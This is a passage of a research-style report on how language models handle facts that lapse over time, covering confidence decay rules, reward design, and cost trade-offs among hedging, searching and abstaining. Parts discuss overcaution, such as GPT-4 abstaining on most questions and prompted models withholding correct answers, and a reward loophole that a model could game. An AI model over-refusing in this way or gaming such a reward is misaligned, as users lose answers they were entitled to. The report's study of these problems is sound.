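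For times that had appeared in training, the model used its stored facts to give two right answers for up to 64% of the pairs in a single run. It had apparently learned what to say at those times without learning a rule that covered the times in between. One small model and one excluded gap can't show that learning such a rule is impossible, but Siavoshian and colleagues were testing an easier skill than recognizing expiry, because their model had already seen every change. A model asked about the present has to allow for changes it never saw.

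There is better evidence that expiry can be learned from labels. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe on dated histories, and it could usually identify which posts had new holders since a model's cutoff, but it did not change the model's answers.

### What training on expiry rates would need

Each training label requires a fact, a date when it was true, and a later date when someone checks whether it still is. Complete histories of office holders, like those Elbadry and colleagues took from Wikidata, provide all three. For example, if a coach served from 2015 to 2019, the statement "this person is the coach" was true in 2016, still held in 2018, and had lapsed by 2020.

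Training data can mislead a model about how long facts last. A job record with no end date may belong to someone who left years ago, and training on it would teach the model that such jobs last longer than they do. Choosing facts because they changed has the opposite effect. *Set the Clock* kept only questions with five or more answers, which suits its purpose, but a model that learned rates of change from them would expect almost every fact to lapse within a couple of years. The histories also cover mostly well-known people. Surveys give average rates for everyone else, but they don't provide labels for individuals.

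The training data needs facts that don't change, such as birthplaces and doctorates, as well as facts that do, such as coaches and employers. Otherwise the model will learn to treat every fact as doubtful. For each kind of attribute, the share of lapsed facts should match the real rate. If about 11% of chief executives leave within a year, about 11% of the one-year examples for chief executives should be lapsed. Raising that share to half, as one might for an ordinary classifier, would teach the model that half of chief executives leave within a year.

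The elapsed time between the two dates should range from weeks to decades, and the test should include some gaps that don't appear in training, as in *Engram Injection*. The calendar years should vary too. Otherwise the model could learn that answers to questions about 2026 tend to have changed, which would stop being useful in 2027.

**Reward.** The model should give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right on the date of the question, and 0 if it isn't. A suitable reward is

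R = y − λ(c − y)²,

where λ sets how much confidence matters. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty, leaving out λ, is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is smallest when c equals p, so the model loses points both for false confidence and for needless hedging.

Without the first term, y, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. The weight λ must also stay below 1. If λ were 2, a best answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12 on average, while the obviously wrong answer would earn 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also concludes that correctness must count for more than the confidence score. It recommends scoring stated confidence this way because rewarding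 abstention as a separate action can make training collapse.

To apply the reward to ordinary sentences, a grader would have to convert their wording into a confidence level. "She was born in Tromsø, though this may have changed" might count as 70% confidence and would lose 0.09λ because the fact is certain.

### Three training items

These items use Nora Tveit, the invented geologist who left Kvartsfjell for the University of Oslo in spring 2026. The evidence in each item is her encyclopedia entry from March 2025.

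| Question | Date of question | Answer from the entry | Label | Similar answers still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Nora Tveit born? | December 2026 | Tromsø | Still right | Practically all |
| Where does Nora Tveit work? | June 2025 | Kvartsfjell | Still right | About 93% |
| Where does Nora Tveit work? | December 2026 | Kvartsfjell | Lapsed | About 70% |

The last column comes from the curve fitted earlier to American jobs, not from the items, and the model would have to learn it from thousands of people. The third item alone would push the model towards zero confidence in "Kvartsfjell", but in about 70 of every 100 similar items the old employer is still right. Over all 100, the average penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.27 for a model that always assigns 95% confidence, 0.25 for one that always assigns 50%, and 0.21 for one that assigns 70%.

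A developer could put the entry and its date in the prompt, or leave them out and ask about facts the model learned in pretraining. The first task is easier because the model can read both dates and only has to learn how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date. A model answering from memory must also work out how old its evidence is. The results of *Engram Injection* suggest that success with dates in the prompt may not carry over to facts stored in the weights, so a test would have to measure the two separately.

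## How far should confidence fall as time passes?

A developer can make confidence fall with time without retraining the model, by using a separate program that lowers the model's original confidence according to the kind of fact and the elapsed time. Zhang and Choi were the first to study this directly for question answering. The idea predates today's language models. *Possibilistic decreasing persistence* (2013) set out a logic that separates what is known at particular times from knowledge about how long such things persist.

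### The rule

The rule multiplies two numbers:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(D ≥ t),

where D is how long the fact lasts and t is the elapsed time. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer, and facts of that kind have a 60% chance of lasting at least three years. After three years, the adjusted confidence is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

The multiplication makes sense because an answer is normally right today only if it was right at first and has stayed right since. The rule leaves out wrong answers that later become right, which should rarely matter. For example, a model that wrongly named Rishi Sunak as British prime minister in early 2022 would have been right by November.

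The rule can only lower confidence. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, the adjusted confidence will be too high as well.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi call the first step *fact duration prediction*. The input is a statement, such as that Vanness Wu is a judge on a television talent show, and the output is a length of time, in this case two years.

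They used BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks. They added "lasting" and two blanks to the end of each statement, since a duration usually needs a number and a unit. A small network then took BERT's internal representation of the blanks and gave a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. Adding the probabilities of all durations at least as long as the elapsed time gives P(D ≥ t).

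The training examples came from two sources:

- **Wikidata histories.** These gave 11,708 examples covering 70 relations. The duration of a fact was the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. One example is that the businessman Patrick Burns lived in Oshawa for 22 years, from 1856 to 1878.
- **News text.** These were 24,089 sentences from CNN and the Daily Mail that mention a duration, such as a report that a goalkeeper had signed a new 12-month contract.

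The Wikidata histories were far more useful for predicting how long facts last, while the news sentences helped more with the duration of everyday events, such as a college tour.

Zhang and Choi report that their models predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. But three years is a large error for a job that lasts two. The models' average error was about 8.4 years, compared with 10.6 for always guessing the average. Part of the models' error comes from having only 13 durations to choose from. Even choosing the closest one every time would leave an average error of 4.2 years.

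### The test on answers from 2018

Zhang and Choi tested the rule on 322 real search queries whose answers can change. They used systems trained on answers from 2018 and graded them against the answers for 2021. In those three years, 157 of the answers had changed. That corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.22 per year, close to the rate for American jobs, although many of the questions aren't about people, such as when a volcano last erupted in Iceland.

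The two systems were T5, which answers from memory, and DPR, which looks for answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For each system, the original confidence was a separate classifier's estimate of the chance that an answer was right. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in 2021, where lower is better.

| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same amount off every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
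| Zero once the predicted duration has passed | 0.185 | 0.268 |
| Zhang and Choi's rule | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero for every answer that really had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The rule reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 51% for T5, from 0.265 to 0.131, and by 46% for DPR. In 2018, before any answers had gone out of date, ECE was 0.13 for T5 and 0.22 for DPR. The rule therefore removed nearly all of the extra calibration error that had built up in three years.

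The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 50–60%, which doesn't match these results; "about half" is a fairer summary. The 50–60% range is closer to the last row of the table, where the reductions are 56% and 60%, but those figures depend on knowing which answers have changed. The range would also fit the reductions of 51% and 59% that come from picking the best version of the method for each system after seeing the results.

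The third row comes from a second predictor, which gives a single duration instead of a set of probabilities. It keeps confidence unchanged until that duration has passed, then sets it to zero. This predictor's durations were slightly more accurate on average, but its ECE was worse. Lowering confidence gradually works better when the predicted duration is often off by years.

### How much the separate adjustments helped

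In the second row of the table, every answer loses the same amount of confidence, and the total loss is the same as under the rule. This achieved 63% of the rule's improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR, so most of the benefit came from lowering confidence overall rather than from knowing which facts change quickly. A developer would still need to know how much to lower it, and in this test that amount came from the duration predictor.

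DPR's remaining advantage, 0.235 compared with 0.259, could be chance. Each of the ten buckets in the calculation holds about 32 answers, so a single answer changes a bucket's accuracy by about three percentage points. Zhang and Choi trained each model once and give no margins of error.

The rule also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. T5's AUROC stayed at about 0.77, while DPR's rose from 0.63 to 0.65. Zhang and Choi then found the confidence level above which 55% of each system's answers had been right in 2018. In 2021, only 27% of T5's answers above that level were right, and the rule raised this to 29%. Lowering confidence in every answer by the same amount did slightly better, at 30.5%. The rule helped DPR much more, raising its figure from 22% to 43.5%.

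Adjusting confidence separately for each fact should help more with biographies than with this test. Every answer in this test can change, and many last between one and ten years. Few are as stable as a birthplace, so lowering confidence equally for all of them does limited harm. In a biography, the same reduction would make a model needlessly unsure where someone was born.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

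No one appears to have repeated this test on a current model. One obstacle is establishing the model's original confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major frontier models and found that GPT-4's was the last to include calibration curves. Outside researchers can measure confidence themselves, but they often leave out facts that can change over time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) doesn't cover such claims, and *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out questions such as who runs Apple because the stored answers may be out of date.

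The closest later test of the factor P(D ≥ t) comes from Elbadry and colleagues, whose formula uses a post's past changes and equals one minus that factor if the hazard rate is constant. The formula ranked changed facts above unchanged ones fairly well for head coaches (AUROC 0.81) and heads of government (0.79), but less well for company owners (0.65). The models' own confidence was close to useless for this ranking, which supports multiplying it by a separate factor for time. But Elbadry and colleagues measured only ranking, so their results don't show whether the adjusted confidence would match the share of right answers.

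Some systems already lower their confidence in a fact as it ages, but not all of them adjust the rate for the kind of fact. *Springdrift* (2026), which runs AI agents with a long-term memory, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days by default. At that rate, 95% confidence in someone's birthplace would fall below one in ten million after two years.

Karhade measured how much a single rate can harm searches of a collection of artificial facts. Searches scored higher when they ranked facts that were still current near the top. Ignoring age gave a score of 0.274, while applying one rate to every fact gave 0.015 because permanent facts sank to the bottom. Separate rates brought the score back to 0.260, which is no better on this measure than ignoring age.

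In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) used exponential decay to flag answers that rely on old evidence. They tested the method on 897 questions about the news, which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from supplied passages. Their score had an AUROC of 0.479 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.556 for the model's own confidence. The method flagged 29% of all answers but only 25% of those that were wrong despite high confidence, so flagging the same number at random would have caught slightly more of these errors. This is a poor test of separate decay rates, though, because all the news passages had the same rate.

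### A worked example

Emil Sandqvist is a fictional 71-year-old. According to a model's evidence, he was born in Uppsala, directs a maritime museum and lives in Gothenburg with his wife, Ingrid. The evidence is two years old, and the model's original confidence in each statement was 0.95.

This example assumes that a man has a 2% chance of dying in a given year and that the annual hazard rate for his job is 0.15. The rates for his home and marriage are also made up. At a constant annual rate h, the chance that a fact stays true for two years is exp(−2h).

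| Statement | Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting two years | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Uppsala | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Alive | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Directs the museum | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Lives in Gothenburg | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Married to Ingrid | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

All five statements started at the same confidence, but two years later the confidence in them ranges from 0.70 to 0.95. A single confidence figure for the whole biography would be wrong for most of them.

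### Is the whole paragraph still right?

A model might put all five statements in one paragraph. If they were independent, the chance that the whole paragraph is right would be

0.95 × 0.91 × 0.70 × 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.45.

This is too low because it counts the risk of Sandqvist's death four times. His job, home and marriage would all end with his death, so each of those three hazard rates already includes the 0.02 for death. The rates in the table add up to 0.27 per year, and subtracting the three extra 0.02s leaves 0.21.

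Over two years, the chance that nothing has changed is therefore exp(−0.42), or 66%, while simple multiplication gives exp(−0.54), or 58%. Counting people also gives 66%. Out of 1,000 people like Sandqvist, about 39 die within two years, and each death makes four statements false at once. Of the 961 survivors, about 657 still have the same job, city and spouse.

The calculation also has to include the original confidence. If the model's original mistakes were independent, the chance that all five statements were correct to begin with is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the chance that the paragraph is correct today is 51%. But mistakes can occur together, for example if the model has confused Sandqvist with someone of the same name. If the five statements were either all correct or all wrong to begin with, the figure would be 0.95 × 0.66, or about 62%.

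Other events, such as a new job in another city, can also make several facts out of date at once. If each fact still goes out of date at the same rate, this overlap raises the chance that the whole paragraph is right, but never above 0.70, the confidence in the least certain statement. Syed and colleagues similarly cap confidence in a conclusion at that of its weakest piece of evidence. As an estimate, the cap can be much too high. If a biography contains 20 independent statements, each with a 95% chance of being right, the cap is 95%, but the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

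Counting a death several times causes a larger error for older people. If Sandqvist were 85, with a 7.8% chance of dying in a year and everything else the same, simple multiplication would give a 36% chance that nothing has changed, when the correct figure is 58%.

The expected number of wrong statements in the original paragraph is about 0.7 whether or not the statements are independent. But a death makes several statements in the same paragraph wrong at once, so the mistakes are concentrated in fewer paragraphs and more of the others are entirely right.

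### When the start date matters

Zhang and Choi's rule compares the elapsed time with the full duration of a fact and ignores how long the fact had already been true. This makes no difference if the hazard rate is constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that the half-life is then also the median time remaining from any moment, a property that only exponential curves have.

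With other curves, the rule can be wrong in either direction. Suppose every job lasts exactly eight years, and a model reads about a job at a random point during it. After three years, the rule leaves confidence unchanged, because three years is less than eight. But three eighths of the jobs will have ended by then, so confidence should be multiplied by 0.625.

In the earlier mix, nine new jobs in ten last one year and the tenth lasts 20. After two years the rule multiplies confidence by 0.1, although about 62% of the jobs in progress on any given day will still be in progress two years later.

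If the start date is known, the correction is simple. For a fact that had already been true for a years, the factor should be

P(D ≥ a + t, given that D ≥ a) = S(a + t) / S(a),

where S is the share of such facts that last at least a given time. If the start date is unknown, the factor should come from data on facts in progress. The curve fitted earlier to American jobs is of this kind.

Zhang and Choi illustrate the error with the Icelandic volcano. In 2018 the answer was an eruption in 2010, and their system predicted that such an answer lasts about ten years. Eight of those years had passed by 2018, but the rule counted only the three from 2018 to 2021, so it missed that a new eruption in March 2021 had changed the answer.

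The estimate of elapsed time can also be wrong, because a model's knowledge may thin out before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance for events after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. If the model is asked in December 2025 about a job with a hazard rate of 0.15 per year, its confidence should then be multiplied by 0.51 instead of 0.74. LLMLagBench dated the drops in the same model's knowledge to 2023, so the right correction depends on which test is more relevant to the question.

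### Rates that change and changes on a schedule

A duration learned from past facts can also be wrong because the world has changed. Zhang and Choi's examples are the world's tallest building, whose record is broken more often as technology improves, and the number of episodes of a television series, which stops changing when the series ends. Similarly, the number of books an author has written usually stops changing when the author dies.

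Small shifts in a rate matter little over short periods. If the yearly turnover of chief executives rises from 10% to 13%, the factor after two years falls from 0.81 to 0.76. An announced resignation matters much more, since it can mean that a post that seemed secure for years will be vacant within weeks. A predictor would have to revise its estimate after the announcement, and Piryani and colleagues found that models often fail to revise their estimates in this way.

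Scheduled changes cause a different error, because a constant rate fits fixed terms as badly here as it did for American presidents. For a university rector with a single four-year term, a rate of 0.25 per year gives a factor of 0.61 after two years and 0.37 after four, when the right factors are close to 1 and 0. Using the term's end date, which is often public, fixes this.

Zhang and Choi suggest modelling regular intervals in future work. *Chronocept* (2025) partly addresses this. It describes when a statement is valid using a curve with a position, width and skew, so the statement can be most relevant some time after its publication. But because the curve is smooth, it can't drop to zero on a known date.

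### Unusual people

An accurate average hazard rate for a group can still be wrong for nearly everyone in it. Suppose half of a group of chief executives are founders who control their companies, with a hazard rate of 0.02, and the other half are hired managers, with a rate of 0.28. The average is 0.15, the same as the rate for Sandqvist's job.

| Share still in post | Founders | Hired managers | Whole group | Rule with the average rate |
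|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 96% | 57% | 77% | 74% |
| After ten years | 82% | 6% | 44% | 22% |

After two years, the rule's estimate is close for the group as a whole but off by about 20 percentage points for each half. After ten years, it is also far too low for the whole group, because most of those who remain are founders.

A duration predictor can avoid some of this if it has enough information about the person. Zhang and Choi point out that predicting how long LeBron James will stay with his team requires knowing that he plays basketball and that basketball players often change teams every few years. For an executive, it would help to know who controls the company. When few pages mention someone, the predictor may have only a job title, and the best available estimate is the average for that title.

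Expected calibration error can hide such mistakes. After two years, the rule gives every executive in the example the same factor, so founders and hired managers with the same original confidence fall into the same bucket. The founders' confidence is too low, the managers' is too high, and the two errors nearly cancel. A developer would have to measure calibration separately for each group to notice the problem.

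## What should a model say or do when a fact may have lapsed?

Suppose again that someone asks in December 2026 where Nora Tveit works, and the model's only evidence is her encyclopedia entry from March 2025. About 70% of similar jobs would have lasted that long. The model could respond in five ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "Nora Tveit works at Kvartsfjell." |
| Dated answer | "In March 2025, Nora Tveit worked at Kvartsfjell." |
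| Hedge | "Nora Tveit works at Kvartsfjell, though this may have changed." |
| Lookup (retrieval before answering) | "Nora Tveit works at the University of Oslo, according to its current staff page." |
| Abstention | "I don't know where Nora Tveit works now." |

The best choice depends on how likely it is that the fact is still true, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much time or money a search would take.

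### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right today, so that 1 − p is the doubt. A right answer without a caveat costs nothing. The other costs depend on six quantities:

- E is the cost to the reader of relying on a wrong answer.
- h is the small cost of reading a date or a hedge.
- r is the share of E that remains if a wrong answer has a caveat, since only some readers will check it.
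- s is the cost of a search in time and money.
- q is the chance that the answer is still wrong after a search.
- A is the cost of getting no answer.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | (1 − p)E |
| Dated answer or hedge | h + (1 − p)rE |
| Lookup, then a dated answer | s + h + qrE |
| Abstention | A |

Comparing the first two rows shows that a caveat is worth adding when the doubt exceeds h / ((1 − r)E). Comparing the second and third shows that a search is worth doing when the doubt exceeds q + s/(rE).

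With the invented values h = 1, r = 0.4, s = 5 and q = 0.03, the thresholds depend on how the reader wants to use the answer.

| Use of the answer | E | Add a caveat if doubt exceeds | Search if doubt exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling a bet | 10 | 17% | never |
| Writing to Tveit at work | 100 | 1.7% | 15.5% |
| Serving a legal notice on her | 1,000 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

For the letter, a model should search if it sees a 30% chance that the fact has lapsed. If it can't search and the penalty for abstaining (A) is 30 points, a dated answer has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13 points, which is much better than abstaining. Abstaining has the lowest expected penalty only when the chance of a lapse exceeds 72.5%.

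If the model could only state the fact plainly or abstain, it should abstain once the doubt exceeds A/E, or 30%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work. Tests that offer only these two options make abstention look more useful than it is for outdated facts, because naming an old employer with a date is still helpful.

The formulas don't distinguish between a dated answer and a hedge, but a dated answer is usually better because it lets the reader judge how old the information is. A hedge like "This may have changed" could apply to information from last week or from 2014. A hedge is better if the model can't tell how old its evidence is, because a wrong date is worse than no date. ChatGPT's claim that Francis was still pope in October 2025 is an example of a wrong date.

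The value of r is the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody appears to have measured how often readers check a job title after seeing a date compared with after seeing a general hedge. If readers ignored caveats, r would be 1, and a search would be worthwhile for the letter at a doubt of only 8%.

### Sample answers for four kinds of fact

The sample answers below also involve Agnes Holm, an invented 85-year-old composer. The model's latest evidence that she was alive is an interview from December 2025, a year before the question.

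| Fact | Doubt due to time | Answer without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Tveit's birthplace | None | "Nora Tveit was born in Tromsø." |
| Tveit's job title | At least 30% | "In March 2025, Tveit headed the survey department at Kvartsfjell. She may have changed jobs since." |
| Tveit's expertise | No measured rate | "An encyclopedia entry from March 2025 describes Tveit as a leading expert on quick clay." |
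| Whether Holm is alive | 7.8% | "Holm was alive in December 2025, when she gave an interview. I have no later information." |

Adding a date to the birthplace would be misleading, because "As of March 2025, Tveit was born in Tromsø" suggests that it could change. The birthplace may still be uncertain if the model's source is weak, in which case the model should mention the source, as in "one local newspaper gives her birthplace as Tromsø".

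Tveit's job title is more likely to be out of date than her employer, because she could have changed departments without leaving Kvartsfjell. If the model can search, it should do so before someone writes to her.

The answer attributes the judgement of Tveit's expertise to a source and a date, so it can't go out of date. Searching for a newer page that also calls her a leading expert wouldn't add much. If the user wants to hire an expert on quick clay, the model should instead look for her recent work and check that she is alive and available.

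The answer about Holm avoids saying either "she is alive" or "she has died". It should also avoid implying either. "Holm is a composer" suggests that she is alive, and "Holm was a composer" suggests that she has died, whereas "Holm composed three operas" is true either way.

### Wrongly dead or wrongly alive

Calling a living person dead is usually a more serious mistake than calling a dead person alive. The person can lose work, their family can be alarmed, and the error can spread to other websites, leaving them to prove that they are alive. Dave Barry complained to Google about such an error and still couldn't get it removed at first. The opposite mistake can also hurt, for example if a charity's invitation to speak reaches the dead person's grieving spouse.

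Let D be the cost of wrongly calling someone dead, L the cost of wrongly calling them alive, and π the probability that they are dead. If the model had to choose one of the two, "dead" would have the lower expected cost when

(1 − π)D < πL, or π > D / (D + L).

If wrongly calling a living person dead is nine times as bad as wrongly calling a dead person alive, the model should be more than 90% sure before it says that someone has died. Age alone almost never justifies that much confidence about a person who was alive a year or two ago. Out of 1,000 Americans like Holm, about 78 would die within the year, so calling all of them dead would be wrong for about 922.

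Age still matters when the model finds an obituary with the right name. Suppose that a search finds an obituary for 90% of people who have died, and that for 2% of living people it finds the obituary of someone else with the same name. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Holm is dead is then

(0.078 × 0.9) / (0.078 × 0.9 + 0.922 × 0.02) ≈ 79%.

For a 40-year-old, whose chance of dying within the year is 0.22%, the same obituary raises the probability of death to only 9%. If the profession and birth date also have to match, the search might return a false match for only 0.1% of living people. The probability of death then rises to 99% for Holm, but only to 66% for the 40-year-old. The search figures are invented, but they show why a model should look for more evidence, such as reports from several news outlets, before concluding that a younger person has died.

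Until a model has evidence that an obituary is for the right person, it can report what it found: "I found an October 2026 obituary for an Agnes Holm, but I can't confirm that she is the composer." This is better than stating that the composer is alive or that she is dead.

Models probably describe dead people as alive more often than they describe living people as dead, even if the first mistake is less serious. A developer who worried only about false reports of death could therefore end up with a model that never accounts for real deaths.

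### What blanket caution costs

The simplest way to avoid outdated answers is to refuse questions about anything that might have changed. Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4 did roughly this in 2023. It abstained on 86% of the 322 questions in their calibration test, including 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answers had not.

That amounts to about 149 abstentions on changed answers and 130 on unchanged ones. Questions whose answers had changed made up 53% of the abstentions, compared with 49% of all the questions. An abstention from GPT-4 was therefore a very weak sign that an answer was out of date. Zhang and Choi also criticised GPT-4 for giving users no indication of how often an answer was likely to change.

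The penalties from the letter example allow a rough comparison. Suppose GPT-4 would otherwise have given the 2018 answer every time. Its mixture of answers and abstentions would then incur a penalty of about 9,200 points over the 322 questions, compared with about 6,600 for giving dated answers to all of them and about 2,300 for searching for all of them.

Newer models can also become too cautious if a developer words the instructions badly. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about mostly obscure subjects and told them to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. They then made the models guess the answers they had withheld. GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%, but it withheld more than half of the correct answers it could have given. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered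 70% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

GPT-5 mini did better when the prompt asked for its confidence, gave it some principles about honesty and stated a score for each outcome: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With those scores, the model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure, because p − (1 − p) must exceed 0.4, where p is its probability of being right. It answered 56% of the questions and gave 81% of the correct answers it could have given, though 36% of its answers were wrong. Withholding the same number of answers, starting with those it had least confidence in, worked slightly better for this model.

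These questions don't specifically test outdated facts. Refusing too little may now be the more common problem in deployed products, since the news assistants in the European Broadcasting Union's test almost never declined to answer.

### Why ordinary confidence is a poor trigger

A model could instead answer when it is confident and abstain or search when it isn't. Models already seem to do this to some extent. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an option to abstain. How confident a model was in the first round strongly predicted whether it abstained in the second, including for GPT-4o. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as other factors, such as how easily a search could find relevant text.

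The researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention by changing the internal activations of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less when they pushed the activations towards high confidence and more when they pushed them towards low confidence. They did not run this test on GPT-4o.

But these were questions with lasting answers, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Low confidence on such a question is a sensible reason to abstain, because it suggests the model never learned the answer properly. An outdated answer, however, is often one the model learned very well. Thousands of pages may have named the same chief executive for a decade, and her resignation doesn't lower the model's confidence in that answer.

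This is why confidence did little better than chance at separating changed posts from unchanged ones in the tests by Elbadry and colleagues described earlier. A system that relies on confidence will tend to search for an obscure poet's birthplace, which can't have changed, but name a famous football club's former coach as the current one without checking.

Writing the decision rule into the prompt may not help either. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models with a rule that gave partial credit for abstaining and told them to answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased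 it.

The models evidently responded to being offered a particular reply, not to the threshold. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was right, the threshold hardly affected their choice. Larger models do respond to the threshold, but not accurately. Moon notes that in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

A developer could calculate the doubt and apply the threshold in a separate program, like the one that lowers confidence over time. Moon tried a simple version, which reliably answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its confidence estimates didn't always carry over to a different set of questions.

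### Deciding when to search

Zhang and Choi tested using a fact's likely duration to decide when to look it up. T5 first answers from memory. If their duration predictor gives at least a 50% chance that the answer has changed, the system discards T5's answer and consults a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.

| System | Right answers in 2021 | Questions that used the new Wikipedia copy |
|---|---|---|
| T5, from memory | 17.4% | 0% |
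| DPR, always searching | 19.6% | 100% |
| T5, with a search if change is likely | 20.5% | 45.7% |

The combined system's lead over constant searching is about three questions out of 322, so it could be chance. The reduction in searches is clearer, since the system did at least as well with fewer than half as many.

A threshold of 50% made sense because the search was so unreliable, but it is far too high for a modern search tool. The table below compares it with the 15.5% threshold for writing to someone at work, using the rates worked out earlier.

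| Fact | Time until a search at 50% doubt | Time until a search at 15.5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Head coach, Paris Saint-Germain | 1.4 years | 4 months |
| British prime minister | 1.9 years | 6 months |
| Employer, American worker | 4.1 years | 8 months |
| Chief executive, large company | 5.9 years | 17 months |
| An 85-year-old American is alive | about 6 years | about 2 years |

With the 50% rule, a model would name a chief executive from memory for almost six years without checking.

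If a developer can run only a fixed number of searches, the trigger has to rank the questions. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by giving their models the right answer for the 20% of questions that each trigger ranked highest and leaving the other answers unchanged.

| Trigger | What it requires | Outdated answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for changed facts | The model's activations and labelled examples | 63% |
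| Change history | Dated records of past holders | 49% |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | The model's output probabilities | 45% |
| Probe for correct answers | The model's activations and labelled examples | 29% |

Random checks would catch about 20%. The two probes differ only in what the researchers trained them to detect, so most of the benefit comes from targeting change instead of correctness. The system using entropy had to check 29% of questions to match the overall accuracy that the probe for changed facts achieved by checking 20%.

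The 45% for entropy is surprisingly high for a measure of confidence and may depend on how the researchers counted. In a second simulation with a different count, the probe caught 66% of the errors due to outdated facts, while no trigger based on confidence caught more than 34%. Two of those triggers also use the model's activations, so access to the activations isn't enough by itself to match the probe.

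Change history is probably the most practical trigger for now. It works with any model, including those whose activations outsiders can't see, and a developer can use average rates for people without a recorded history. The probe is more accurate, but its results so far come only from small models, and the simulation assumed that every search finds the right answer. The test also didn't include deaths, but a life table already gives a usable estimate of the chance that someone has died.

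### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the system prompt in English, includes a version dated 9 November 2026. It says Claude's knowledge isn't reliable past the end of May 2026. For questions about current events, such as who holds an office, Anthropic instructs Claude to give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. Claude should mention the cutoff only when relevant and keep caveats brief.

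Anthropic broadened the instruction over the year. In the January version (*Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, 2026), Anthropic told Claude to add a warning when asked about current events, such as the status of elected officials. By February, Anthropic had added a general rule for any answer that later events could have changed. In the November version, Anthropic still tells Claude to mention when later events may have changed an answer and to suggest a web search.

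Taken literally, this instruction would require a warning about almost every living person, since anyone could have died or changed jobs since May. The prompt gives no rates at which different facts go out of date, so Claude has to judge which ones are doubtful enough to need a warning. The prompt also measures a fact's age from the cutoff, which underestimates the age if the person's only trace online is a staff page from 2017.

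The November prompt has no instruction about whether a person is alive. The closest is a rule that Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff that it can't verify. David Hockney died 11 days after Claude Opus 5's cutoff, so if a user mentions his death, the model without search should accept that it is possible and say that it can't check. The same rule would stop it from repeating a false report of someone's death. The rule doesn't help if the user only asks for living painters to invite.

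In the September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic goes further on invented answers, telling the model to flag any name or fact it can't verify and to admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. By that standard, an answer that may be outdated is still worth giving with a warning, but the model shouldn't make one up.

Developers sometimes also put the new fact in the prompt, as Anthropic did for the American president. Willison found that Anthropic dropped the line with Claude 4.7, whose training data was recent enough to make it unnecessary. Developers can add such facts for a handful of prominent people, but not for everyone.

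Anthropic's constitution sets out general principles for Claude's behaviour. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company applies one of them, political even-handedness, by rewarding suitable answers during training and repeating the principle in the system prompt. Anthropic could use the same methods for facts that may be out of date. Its page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff for each model and warns users that the model may lack information about later events.

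OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's errors, along with trying to avoid the errors and giving users what they need to decide for themselves (OpenAI, 2025). According to the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, while avoiding factual errors is a stronger, user-level rule. This ordering suits outdated facts, because a search that corrects an outdated answer is usually better than a warning about it. But a fact about who coaches a team needs a warning sooner than one about who runs a company, and a general rule about uncertainty doesn't cover that difference.

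### Does routine search make hedging unnecessary?

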